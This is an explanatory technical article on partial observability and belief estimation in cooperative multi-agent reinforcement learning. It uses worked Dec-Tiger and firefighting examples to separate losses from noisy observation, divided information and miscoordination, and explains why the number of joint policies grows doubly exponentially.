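# Partial observability and belief estimation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

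## What agents see, what they believe, and the two-door example

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn by trial and error in one environment, each affecting what the others experience. An agent can be any program that takes in information and chooses actions, such as the controller of a warehouse robot or a router in a communication network. Under partial observability, an agent's information leaves out part of what matters. A robot's camera cannot see around corners, and a router can measure its own queue but not the queue three hops away. Belief estimation uses everything an agent has perceived so far to estimate how probable each hidden possibility is.

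An agent in a team is missing more information than an agent acting alone. It lacks facts about the environment, and it also doesn't know what its teammates have observed, which affects what they do next. Much of the research concerns cooperative teams, where all agents receive the same reward. No agent in such a team gains by misleading another, so any loss from limited views comes from missing information rather than from deception.

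The standard model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It extends two older single-agent models, one in which the agent sees everything and one in which it sees only part.

### One agent that sees everything

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a Markov decision process (MDP) as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states, where a state is everything about the environment that determines what happens next, and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. In an MDP, the agent always knows which state it is in, though it may be very unsure what its action will do.

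In an MDP, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, and because of it a policy (a rule for choosing actions) needs only the current state and, if the task has a fixed end, the number of steps left. The usual aim is to maximize the expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over the horizon (the number of steps in the task). If the task has no fixed end, a discount factor below 1 shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite.

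Planning and reinforcement learning use the same description of the task. A planner has T and R from the start, while a reinforcement learner has to find good behaviour without them, by acting and collecting rewards.

### One agent that sees part

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps those four parts and adds two: Ω, the set of observations the agent can receive, and O(o | s′, a), the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a large office building. It sometimes overshoots its turns, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner.

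*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) explains why responding only to the latest observation fails. If two states look the same to an agent but call for different actions, the agent may well act the same way in both, even if it knows the right action for every state. Some randomness helps a little because, as Kaelbling and colleagues note, a robot with one fixed response to each observation tends to get stuck in loops. To do better, the agent needs to remember its history, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far, which gets longer at every step.

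A belief is a more compact substitute for the history, a probability distribution b over the states in which b(s) is the probability of state s given that history. Storing only the most probable state would save even more space, but it would discard the agent's degree of uncertainty, which can affect what the agent should do. A robot should drive on if it is sure of its position, but if it is lost, it should perhaps stop and look for a landmark.

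After each step the agent replaces its old belief b with a new one, b′. Say it has taken action a and received observation o. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible new state s′:

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) · Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

Each piece simplifies. Once the new state and the action are fixed, the old belief has no bearing on the observation, so the first factor is just O(o | s′, a). The second is the chance of arriving in s′, summed over all the states the agent might have been in before: Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s). The denominator is the same for every s′ and only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Dropping it, and writing ∝ for "proportional to", leaves

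b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum is a prediction the agent could make before the observation arrives. The factor in front then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers the probability of the others.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal, but the other three squares look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west; a move into the wall at either end leaves it where it was. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the three plain squares. After it tries to move east once and doesn't see the goal, its belief over the four squares is (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second such move, its belief is (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74). The agent can be fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, even though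 the squares it has seen look identical, because from further west it would probably have reached the goal.

An agent can discard its history and keep only its current belief b, because the belief update uses only b, the action a and the observation o. If two histories end in the same belief, then for any next action they give the same probability of each observation, the same expected reward Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), and the same updated belief after each observation. This holds at every later step until the task ends, so an agent can't increase its expected reward by distinguishing the two histories. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. It turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs, although there are infinitely many of them.

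Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this new MDP is odd because the agent appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is somewhere good. This is harmless if T and O are correct, because the belief then matches the true probabilities. That match is no longer guaranteed if either is wrong, and a learning agent starts out without T or O.

### The tiger problem for one agent

The best-known toy POMDP has a single agent in front of two doors. A tiger is behind one and a treasure is behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely at the start. The agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with large language models, still uses the problem with the usual numbers. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening the door to the treasure gives +10, and opening the door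 to the tiger gives −100.

Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left, so b = 0.5 at first. Listening does not move the tiger, so only the correction step changes b. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, the weight for "left" is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the weight for "right" is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives b = 0.85. A second sound from the left gives weights of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so b ≈ 0.97. If the second sound had come from the right instead, the two weights would have been equal and b would have returned to 0.5.

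Sounds from opposite sides cancel, so the belief depends only on how many more sounds came from the left than from the right. An agent that has heard left, right, left, left, right has the same belief it had after the first sound, so it can forget the other four.

The agent also uses its belief to decide when to stop listening. After one sound, b = 0.85, and opening the right-hand door gives an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After a second sound that agrees with the first, b ≈ 0.97 and the average reward is about +6.7. The break-even point is b = 10/11, or roughly 0.91, so the agent needs two agreeing sounds before opening the door.

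### Several agents that each see part

A Dec-POMDP puts several agents into such an environment and gives them one reward between them. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, credit the model to Daniel Bernstein and colleagues in 2002 and define it by nine parts. With Ω again for the observations, the tuple is ⟨n, S, A, T, R, Ω, O, h, b⁰⟩:

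- n is the number of agents.
- S is the set of states, as before.
- A is the set of joint actions. A joint action a = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ contains one action for each agent.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of the next state, which now depends on what all the agents do.
- R(s, a) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Ω is the set of joint observations o = ⟨o₁, …, oₙ⟩. Agent i receives only its own component, oᵢ.
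- O(o | s′, a) is the probability of a joint observation after joint action a has led to state s′.
- h is the horizon.
- b⁰ is the probability distribution from which the first state comes.

Aras and Dutech (2010), in *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs*, describe the order of events in one step. The agents act at the same time, and the team earns its reward. The state changes according to T, and each agent then receives its own observation.

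The problem is decentralised because of a separate rule about policies, which requires agent i to choose its action using only its own history. The same nine-part tuple could also describe a team whose members hear everything their colleagues hear. Recent applied work keeps this rule. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), the tuple has a discount factor and allows an infinite horizon, but each agent still selects its action from its local sequence of actions and observations.

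A joint policy consists of one such policy for each agent, and solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected return. The agents do not need to randomise, since Oliehoek and colleagues prove that at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic. Under a deterministic policy, an agent does not need to remember its own actions, because it can reconstruct them from its observations.

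Dec-POMDPs differ in how much the observations reveal about the state. In the easiest case, each agent's own observation identifies the state, so the problem reduces to an MDP with several agents. The agents don't need to remember past observations, and the remaining risk is that two agents choose different plans, either of which would have worked if both had followed it. In a Dec-MDP, the agents' combined observations identify the state, though no single one has to. For example, the state might be the list of positions of a fleet of robots, each of which can measure only its own position. In the general case, even the combined observations leave some doubt about the state.

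In a Dec-MDP such as the robot fleet, free and instant communication would let every robot see the whole state, eliminating partial observability. A team in the general case would still face a POMDP after sharing everything. At the extreme, where no agent observes anything useful, the team can only carry out a sequence of actions fixed in advance.

### Dec-Tiger: two agents, two doors

*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) added a second agent to the tiger problem. This version, Dec-Tiger, became a standard test problem. It has two states, tiger on the left and tiger on the right, each with probability 0.5 at the start. Each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door, which makes nine joint actions. Each agent receives one of two observations, a sound from the left or a sound from the right. Neither agent can observe what the other does.

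If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Both are right with probability 0.7225, they disagree with probability 0.255, and both are wrong with probability 0.0225. Even together, the two sounds do not determine the tiger's location, so Dec-Tiger belongs to the general case.

The rewards go to the team as a whole:

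| What the two agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | −101 |

Most of these rewards are sums of the single-agent rewards. For example, +9 is +10 for the treasure and −1 for listening. The exceptions occur when both agents open a door and at least one meets the tiger. If both open the tiger door, the reward is −50 instead of −200, and if they open different doors, it is −100 instead of −90. So if one agent opens a door, the other does best in that step by opening the same door, wherever the tiger is. If the treasure is behind that door, opening it too gives +20, while listening gives +9 and opening the other door gives −100. If the tiger is behind it, the same three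 actions give −50, −101 and −100.

Nair and colleagues also tested a second reward function, in which the agents receive no penalty if they both open the right-hand door when the tiger is behind it. Returns under the two functions are not comparable.

As soon as either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is reset at random, with probability 0.5 for each door, and the game continues. Both agents then hear a sound that is equally likely to come from either side, so it carries no information. Neither agent perceives the attack, the treasure or the reward. An agent that opened a door can infer the reset from its own action, but a teammate that was listening has no sign that anything happened. Oliehoek and colleagues concede that it would arguably be more natural to end the episode there, or to let the agents observe what they found. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) describes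 the reset as basically a way to keep the game going.

Papers disagree about whether agents observe the reward. Aras and Dutech write that agents are aware of their own observations and reward, whereas Oliehoek and colleagues assume that agents do not observe rewards, reasoning that anything an agent can learn from belongs among its observations. The difference would matter a lot in Dec-Tiger, where a listening agent that received +9 or −101 instead of −2 would realise at once that its teammate had opened a door and that everything it had heard so far was out of date. In practice the two accounts are equivalent, because the policies that Aras and Dutech compute depend only on actions and observations.

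Researchers still use the problem, sometimes with changes. For example, *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) adds a 75% chance that the agents pass each other their full histories whenever both listen.

### Why an acting agent cannot compute the joint belief

Someone who held both agents' histories could track the tiger with the same Bayes update as before, using joint actions and joint observations:

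b′(s′) ∝ O(⟨o₁, o₂⟩ | s′, ⟨a₁, a₂⟩) Σₛ T(s′ | s, ⟨a₁, a₂⟩) b(s)

The result is the joint belief. A planner can compute it before the game by working through the possible courses of play, and Aras and Dutech use it this way to compute the value of a joint policy. Agent 1 can't compute it during the game, because the formula requires both agents' actions and observations, and agent 1 knows a₁ and o₁ but not o₂ or, in general, a₂.

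Suppose both agents listen once and agent 1 hears the tiger on the left. Its belief in "left" is then 0.85, as it would be for an agent alone. If agent 2 also heard left, the joint belief is 0.97, the same as for one agent after two agreeing sounds. If agent 2 heard right, the sounds cancel and the joint belief is 0.5. Agent 1 can work out that the sounds agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so the average joint belief is 0.745 × 0.97 + 0.255 × 0.5 ≈ 0.85. Agent 1's belief is therefore correct given what it heard, but it averages over two situations that agent 1 cannot tell apart. In one, the team has good reason to open the right-hand door, and in the other it should go on listening.

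The missing a₂ does damage of a different kind. Say agent 1 listens again and hears a second sound from the left. If agent 2 was certainly listening both times, agent 1's belief rises to 0.97. Now let agent 2 toss a coin on the second step between listening and opening a door. The two sounds then support a belief of only

(0.5 × 0.7225 + 0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.745 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.78

which is lower than after the first sound alone. There is a fair chance that the tiger has moved and that the second sound was noise.

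Nair and colleagues assume that the agents know each other's policies, because one planner computes all of them before the game starts. Agent 1 still can't be sure what agent 2 will do, because a policy maps a history to an action and agent 1 does not have agent 2's history. Each agent therefore keeps a distribution over pairs of a state and a possible sequence of the teammate's observations. Even a perfectly accurate belief about the tiger alone would not be enough to choose an action, because the reward for opening a door depends on what the teammate does at the same moment.

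## How limited views lead to conflicting and redundant actions

A cooperative team can fall short of the best possible return for three reasons. The agents may be uncertain about the state. Their information may be divided, so that none knows what its teammates have observed or how they will act on it. They may also fail to agree on one of several equally good plans. A single agent can have only the first problem, because it has no teammates to predict or agree with.

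Three different problems can lead to the same redundant action. Suppose two warehouse robots drive to the same shelf when only one was needed. Both may have misread the stock level at another shelf. Each may have known where the work was but not that the other had seen it too. Or both may have known everything, including that there were two shelves to visit, and happened to pick the same one. Better sensors would help in the first case, sharing observations would help in the second, and a rule such as "the lower-numbered robot goes left" would be enough in the third.

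Dec-Tiger is small enough to put a number on the first two losses.

### Three teams facing the same tiger

Take Dec-Tiger with a horizon of three steps, and compare three teams that differ only in what their members know.

| What each agent knows | Best expected return |
|---|---|
| Where the tiger is, at every step | 60 |
| Every sound that either agent has heard | 13.02 |
| Only the sounds it has heard itself | 5.19 |

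Agents that know the state open the treasure door together three times, for a return of 3 × 20 = 60. The pooled-observation value is the best return the team could get if its members shared all their observations instantly and without a penalty for communicating. Oliehoek and Vlassis's *Q-value Heuristics for Approximate Solutions of Dec-POMDPs* reports this value as 13.0155, and the best return for a team that cannot communicate as 5.19.

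Noisy hearing therefore reduces this team's reward by about 47, from 60 to 13.02. Divided information reduces it by a further 7.8. A single agent in the three-step tiger problem loses reward only from noisy hearing. It would earn 30 if it knew the state, and it earns 2.72 by listening twice and opening a door if the sounds agree.

The 47 depends on when the informed team sees the state. Oliehoek and Vlassis report 38 instead of 60 because they let the agents see the state only after their first action. Those agents listen once, for −2, and then open the treasure door twice. Measured from 38, noisy hearing lowers the reward by about 25, and the other 22 is lost because the agents must take their first action without knowing the state. The 7.8 is the same whether the baseline is 60 or 38.

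The ratio between the two losses also does not generalize to other problems. In a Dec-MDP such as the robot fleet, once the first observations arrive, a team that pooled them would do as well as one told the state, so divided information would account for the whole loss.

### Where the 5.19 comes from

Under the best policy without communication, both agents listen twice. If an agent hears the tiger behind the same door both times, it opens the other door at the third step. Otherwise, it listens again.

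Wherever the tiger is, an agent's two sounds are both correct with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, both wrong with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, and in disagreement with probability 0.255. The agents' errors are independent, so the probability of a joint outcome is the product of the two agents' individual probabilities, doubled when their outcomes differ, since either agent could have either outcome. For example, the probability that one agent opens the treasure door while the other listens is 2 × 0.7225 × 0.255 ≈ 0.368.

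| What happens at the third step | Probability | Team reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 52.2% | +20 | +10.44 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 36.8% | +9 | +3.32 |
| Both listen | 6.5% | −2 | −0.13 |
| They open different doors | 3.25% | −100 | −3.25 |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | 1.1% | −101 | −1.16 |
| Both open the tiger door | 0.05% | −50 | −0.03 |

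The contributions add up to 9.19. The first two rounds of listening cost 4, which leaves 5.19.

The clearest case of conflict is when the agents open different doors, which happens in about one in thirty games and lowers the average return by 3.25. Both agents have reasoned correctly from what they heard, but one has heard the tiger twice on the left and the other has heard it twice on the right, so each is 97% sure of a different answer.

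The team that pools its observations earns more from the same sounds. It also listens twice, which gives it four sounds to use. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2013) gives the joint beliefs after these four sounds. If all four came from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.999. With three from the left and one from the right, the probability is 0.970, and with two from each side it is 0.5. The agents open a door together in the first two cases and listen again in the last.

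Both teams have paid 4 to listen, so the whole gap of 7.8 opens up at the third step, and it has three parts:

- In 36.8% of games, three sounds are right and one is wrong. The pooled agents both open the treasure door and earn 20. Without communication, the agent with the wrong sound has heard one from each side, so it listens while its teammate opens the door, and the team earns 9. This costs 11 × 0.368 ≈ 4.05.
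- In 3.25% of games, one agent has two correct sounds and the other has two wrong ones. The pooled agents would recognise a tie and listen for −2. The separated agents open different doors for −100, which costs 98 × 0.0325 ≈ 3.19.
- In 1.1% of games, three sounds are wrong and one is right. The pooled team does badly here too, since both agents open the tiger door for −50, but a separated agent opens it alone for −101. This costs a little under 0.6.

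More than half of the loss therefore comes from cases where the team finds the treasure and earns a positive reward, but one agent listens when it could have helped open the door. Aras and Dutech identify the difference between +20 and +9 as the part of the reward function that encourages agents to coordinate. Without communication, even fully cooperative agents often miss this extra reward.

### Why neither agent should act differently

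The agents would still incur these losses if they reasoned more carefully about each other. Suppose an agent has heard the tiger twice on the left and its teammate follows the policy above. The agent can calculate that there is a 4.4% chance its teammate has heard two sounds from the right and is about to open the left-hand door, but it can't tell whether this has happened. Opening the right-hand door is still the better choice, because it gives the team an average reward of 11.06 in that step, compared with 3.72 for listening.

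The agent that heard one sound from each side still has a belief of 0.5 about the tiger's location. It also knows that its teammate will open a door with probability 0.745, because two sounds agree that often. If the teammate opens a door, the agent should open the same one, whichever it is. But because their information is divided, the agent doesn't know which door that will be. Opening one at random would bring the team −42.3 on average, against 3.72 for listening.

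The team could rule out collisions by agreeing beforehand that only one agent may open a door, while the other listens at every step. That plan earns −0.28 over three steps, 5.5 less than the policy that accepts an occasional collision. If neither agent ever opened a door, the team would earn −6.

The policy worth 5.19 is thus optimal for agents that know only what they have heard. It is suboptimal only in comparison with a team that has more information, so calling its collisions (3.25%) mistakes judges the agents by information they lack. An observer with both agents' histories could see that the collisions were avoidable, but neither agent has both.

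### What caution is worth at four steps

With a fourth step, the optimal policy is for both agents to listen three times, after which each opens a door only if all three sounds it heard agree. Oliehoek and colleagues give this policy's value as 4.8028.

They compare it with a policy from a cruder method that plans forward one step at a time and values everything after the current step as if the agents were about to see the state. Under that policy, the agents open a door after two matching sounds and earn 3.19. This is the three-step return of 5.19 minus 2, because both agents only listen from the door-opening step until the game ends.

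The crude method goes wrong at the third step because it assumes the agents are about to see where the tiger is. Under that assumption, they would earn 20 at the fourth step whatever they did at the third, so another sound would be worthless and only the immediate rewards of opening a door and listening would matter. After two rounds of listening, these are 9.19 for opening and −2 for listening, so the method favors opening. In the real game the state stays hidden, and a third sound is the only way to find out more. Oliehoek and Vlassis describe this as a known weakness of such calculations in single-agent problems as well: they undervalue actions that provide information but no reward.

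Both four-step policies include three rounds of listening, and both pay 6 for them. The whole difference of 1.61 comes from the one step in which agents may open doors:

| Outcome of that step | Opening after two agreeing sounds | Opening after three |
|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 52.2% | 37.7% |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 36.8% | 47.0% |
| Both listen | 6.5% | 14.6% |
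| They open different doors | 3.25% | 0.41% |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | 1.1% | 0.26% |
| Both open the tiger door | 0.05% | 0.001% |

The cautious agents open the treasure door together much less often, which lowers their reward by 2.90. They also open different doors one-eighth as often, which nearly offsets that loss by adding 2.84. Their overall advantage comes mostly from two smaller changes: one agent finds the treasure alone more often, and one agent meets the tiger alone less often.

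An agent acting alone cannot conflict with a teammate, and two matching sounds are enough to give opening a door a positive expected reward. In a team, a third sound makes each agent surer of the tiger's position and also makes two confident agents less likely to disagree. Reducing disagreement matters so much because the penalty for opening different doors is five times the reward for finding the treasure together.

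The extra step still leaves the team worse off, at 4.80 against 5.19, because Dec-Tiger has no action for stopping. Both agents must act at every additional step, and listening, the safe action with the smallest penalty, reduces the reward by 2. Better timing recovers 1.61 of that.

A related mistake is to value the future as if the agents were about to pool their observations. Oliehoek and Vlassis point out that a planner using this assumption assigns no value to an action whose only benefit is to let one agent learn what the other has observed. Such an action could be very useful when the agents don't actually pool their observations.

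### Two firefighters and three houses

In Dec-Tiger, it usually helps when both agents choose the same door, but in many other tasks, agents that make the same choice lose reward by duplicating work. Oliehoek and colleagues use a firefighting problem in which making the same choice can either help or duplicate work.

Two agents fight fires in a row of three houses. Each house has a fire level, a whole number that is 0 if the house is not burning. At every step the team's reward is minus the sum of the fire levels, so a perfect score would be 0. The agents start outside the houses, and the initial fire levels are random, with every level equally likely. At each step, each agent chooses a house to go to. What happens at a burning house depends on how many agents are there and on whether the fire next door is helping it along:

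| Agents at a burning house | No neighbouring house is burning | A neighbouring house is burning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Level rises by 1 with probability 0.4 | Level rises by 1 with probability 0.8 |
| One | Level falls by 1 for certain | Level falls by 1 with probability 0.6 |
| Two | Fire goes out | Fire goes out |

A house that isn't burning can catch fire only from a burning neighbour, with probability 0.8.

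How much a second agent helps at a house depends on the fire there and at neighbouring houses. If the level is 1 and no neighbour is burning, one agent is sure to put the fire out, and the other wastes a step. If the level is 2 and a neighbour is burning, one agent lowers the level by only 0.6 on average, while two lower it by 2, so the second agent adds 1.4.

It could instead visit another house, say one at level 1 that also has a burning neighbour. That fire grows by 0.8 on average if no agent is there and shrinks by 0.6 if one is. The difference is again 1.4, so the two choices are equally good, at least for the next step. With slightly different fires, one choice would be clearly better.

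A team that could see the fire levels would repeat this comparison at each step, but the agents in this problem can't see them. Each agent learns only whether it sees flames at the house it has just visited, and nothing about the other two houses. The flames are also an unreliable sign of fire. The agent sees them with probability 0.2 if the house is not burning, 0.5 if the fire level is 1, and 0.8 if the level is higher.

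The optimal plan for three steps has a value of −5.7370, and it divides the houses between the agents before either has seen anything. One agent goes first to the middle house. Oliehoek and colleagues explain that fighting the fire there also helps stop it spreading to the houses on either side. The other agent goes to the third house, stays there if it sees flames, and otherwise moves to the first house.

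This arrangement avoids sending both agents to one house at the outset, when they have no reason to think any particular house needs two. But it leaves the first house unattended at the first step, even if that house has the worst fire in the row. When the third house isn't burning, the agent there still sees flames one time in five and stays where it isn't needed. And if the middle house has a serious fire, the second agent can't learn that it would be more useful there. Like the tiger policy, the plan is the best one available to agents with these observations, though someone who could see all three houses could often improve on it.

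*Incremental Clustering* illustrates the same tension with robots that collect rubbish in an office. One robot can carry a small bin, but a large bin takes more than one, so spreading out helps the robots collect small bins but makes large ones harder to collect. No robot knows what the others have observed or how much charge they have left.

### When several plans are equally good

The firefighting plan has three variants. The two agents are interchangeable, so they could swap roles. The row of houses is symmetrical, so the agent that starts at the third house could start at the first instead. All four plans have the same value, provided both agents follow the same one.

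Suppose instead that each agent picks one of the four plans at random and carries out its own part. Each starts at the middle house with probability 1/2 and at either end with probability 1/4. They start at the same house with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8, and with probability 1/8 they take the two ends and leave the middle unattended. So half the time, the team fails to start with one agent at the middle house and the other at an end, as it would under any of the four plans, and more information about the fires would not fix this.

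*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives an example with no hidden state. Two robots need to recharge, and there are two charging bays that each hold one robot. Each robot chooses a bay without knowing the other's choice. If the robots are identical, face a symmetrical situation and follow the same fixed rule, they will always choose the same bay. If each tossed a coin instead, they would choose different bays half of the time.

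Even if both robots know everything about the bays, neither has a reason to prefer one. *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (2025) makes this point about identical resources in general: each player wants the resource that the fewest others choose, but has no basis for guessing which that will be. This is a problem even when each player has a definite plan, because the others can't know what it is.

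*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "miscoordination" for any case in which agents with the same clear objective fall short of the best joint behaviour. That covers both the robots at the charging bays and the agents at the two doors. Distinguishing the two is still useful, because agents can agree in advance which of several equally good plans to follow, but they cannot learn from such an agreement what their teammates will hear.

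None of the 7.8 in reward lost in Dec-Tiger comes from the agents failing to agree on a plan, because a planner computes both policies together before the game and gives each agent its part. Oliehoek and colleagues describe coordination as a problem in addition to partial observability, and a joint plan solves it.

Agents that improve their behaviour separately can settle on a plan that is plainly bad. In Dec-Tiger, for example, both agents might know the tiger is on the left and still be set to open the left-hand door, which gives the team a reward of −50. Either agent would make things worse by switching alone, although the team would gain 70 if both switched to the other door. Game theorists call such a combination an equilibrium, and a shared reward does not ensure that a team reaches the best one. Aras and Dutech note that planning methods which improve one agent's policy at a time,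 with the others held fixed, are guaranteed only to reach some equilibrium. *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (2026) addresses the same problem in teams of robots and examines when a little communication would rule out the bad equilibria.

### Duplicated work in search and coverage

Outside toy problems, researchers usually measure redundancy by counting what more than one agent has covered, but their exact measures differ, which affects how to interpret the results. *VORL-EXPLORE* (2026), which studies robots exploring a building or other mapped area, measures the share of visited cells that at least two robots visited at any time before exploration ended. The robots share a map but choose their targets independently, so they can still duplicate work. The objective therefore includes both the time taken and a penalty for overlap.

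*Density-Driven Optimal Control for Non-Uniform Area Coverage in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) measures redundancy by work rather than by cells. Each part of an area needs a certain amount of attention, and redundancy is the percentage by which the team's total effort exceeds the amount required. If all agents can communicate, the excess is zero. When they can exchange information only with agents a metre or two away, they lose track of what more distant teammates have finished, and some of them repeat that work. The agents follow a hand-designed control method, so learning did not cause the repetition.

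Duplicated effort matters more when a task leaves little time to spare. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), four agents search a 50-by-50 grid for a hidden target, and two to four of them, depending on the version of the task, must reach it within 200 steps. Each agent sees the 5-by-5 square of cells around it, and each move reveals at most five new cells, so in 200 moves it can see at most 1,025 of the 2,500 cells. If all four agents followed the same route, they would see at most 41% of the grid and could miss the target, whereas they would have enough range to see the whole grid if they kept apart.

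*Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026) measures redundant coverage in a team of drones that learned to position themselves to cover nodes on the ground. The overlap rate is the fraction of covered nodes that are within range of more than one drone at the same moment. With five drones, ten nodes, partial observability and restricted communication, the overlap rate was 0.12. Without communication, it rose to 0.19.

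Some of that overlap may be unavoidable, since two drones covering different nodes can both be in range of a third node between them. The change from 0.12 to 0.19 is therefore better evidence of wasted effort than either figure alone. It does not show whether the drones overlapped because they had different information or because they failed to agree on a plan, since a message can both report what a drone has seen and help decide which drone goes where. In the same experiments, MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent learning algorithm, lost about 10% of its coverage when the drones could see only part of the environment instead of all of it. That loss also has more than one possible cause, because a drone with a limited view knows less about both the nodes and the other drones.

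## How the problem grows with agents, observations and time

Exact returns for Dec-Tiger, such as 5.19 over three steps, can be computed only because the problem is tiny. With more agents, observations or steps, finding the best joint policy soon becomes infeasible. Researchers often blame the "curse of dimensionality", a phrase that covers growth in the number of states, joint actions and policies. The number of states and joint actions grows even for a team that sees everything, but the number of policies grows much faster because each agent has to act on its own history.

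### States and joint actions

Suppose the state is the positions of some robots on a 20×20 grid, and robots can share a cell. One robot has 400 possible positions, two robots have 400² = 160,000 joint placements, and ten have 400¹⁰, or about 10²⁶. A joint belief must assign a probability to each joint placement.

If each robot can move in four directions or stay put, ten robots have 5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million joint actions. In general, n agents with |Aᵢ| actions each have |Aᵢ|ⁿ joint actions, and the number of joint observations grows in the same way. The simplest reinforcement learning methods keep a table with the estimated value of every action in every state. That table would have about 10³³ entries for the team of ten robots.

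Each robot still chooses among only five actions, but a planner or learner that has to compare the robots' joint actions faces 9.8 million of them.

### Policies

An agent that saw the whole state would need one action for each state and step. An agent in a Dec-POMDP needs an action for every history it might have. The planner need only consider deterministic policies, so it can count sequences of observations alone. There is one such sequence before the first step, the empty one. If the agent can receive |Ωᵢ| different observations, there are |Ωᵢ| sequences before the second step, |Ωᵢ|² before the third, and so on. Over h steps this adds up to

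1 + |Ωᵢ| + … + |Ωᵢ|^(h−1) = (|Ωᵢ|^h − 1) / (|Ωᵢ| − 1)

For each sequence the policy can specify any of |Aᵢ| actions, so the number of deterministic policies for one agent is

|Aᵢ|^((|Ωᵢ|^h − 1) / (|Ωᵢ| − 1))

An agent in Dec-Tiger has three actions and two observations. With two agents, the number of joint policies is the square of the number for one:

| Steps | Observation sequences | Policies for one agent | Joint policies |
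|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3³ = 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 3⁷ = 2,187 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | 3¹⁵ ≈ 14.3 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 3³¹ ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 6 | 63 | 3⁶³ ≈ 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁶⁰ |

This growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. Each extra step slightly more than doubles the number of sequences, so it more than squares the number of policies. A computer that checked a billion joint policies per second would finish the four-step game in under two and a half days but would need about 12 trillion years for the five-step game.

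Adding steps increases the number of joint policies more than adding agents does. In the four-step game, a third agent with the same actions and observations would multiply the number by 14.3 million, while a fifth step for the original two agents would multiply it by about 2 × 10¹⁵. A larger set of observations also greatly increases the number. Oliehoek and colleagues list a problem in which two robots push boxes, with four actions and five observations each. It has about 7 × 10¹⁸⁷ joint policies at four steps.

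The number of states matters much less here. In a brute-force search, the time needed to evaluate each policy grows in proportion to the number of states, but the number of policies doesn't depend on it. The firefighting problem has 432 states (three fire levels for each of three houses, and four positions for each agent), while Dec-Tiger has two. Agents in both problems have three actions and two observations, so the number of joint policies is the same. When Oliehoek and colleagues ran the same exact search on four steps of each problem, it took 563 seconds for Dec-Tiger and 1,002 seconds for firefighting, less than twice as long for 216 times as many states.

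### A search that makes almost no wrong turns

That exact search, multi-agent A-star, avoids checking every joint policy. It builds policies one step at a time, starting from the nine possible first joint actions. Each partial policy gets an optimistic estimate of its total return, which is the expected reward for the steps already planned plus an upper bound on the reward for the rest. The search extends the partial policy with the highest estimate. Once it has a complete policy, it can discard every partial policy whose estimate is below the complete policy's value without losing the optimum.

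The upper bounds assume that the agents have more information than they really do. The loosest bound assumes that they will see the state, a tighter one assumes that they will pool their observations, and an even tighter one assumes that they will share observations only after a one-step delay. With this last bound, the search evaluated 6,651 partial and complete joint policies in three-step Dec-Tiger and 301,333,698 in the four-step version.

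The total of 6,651 is the sum of 9, 81 and 6,561. There are nine joint actions for the first step. At the second step, each agent has two possible histories and so 3² = 9 ways to respond to them, which makes 9² = 81 for the pair. At the third step, each agent has four possible histories and so 3⁴ = 81 ways to respond, which makes 81² = 6,561 for the pair. Each number appears only once in the sum, so the search extended only one candidate at each level.

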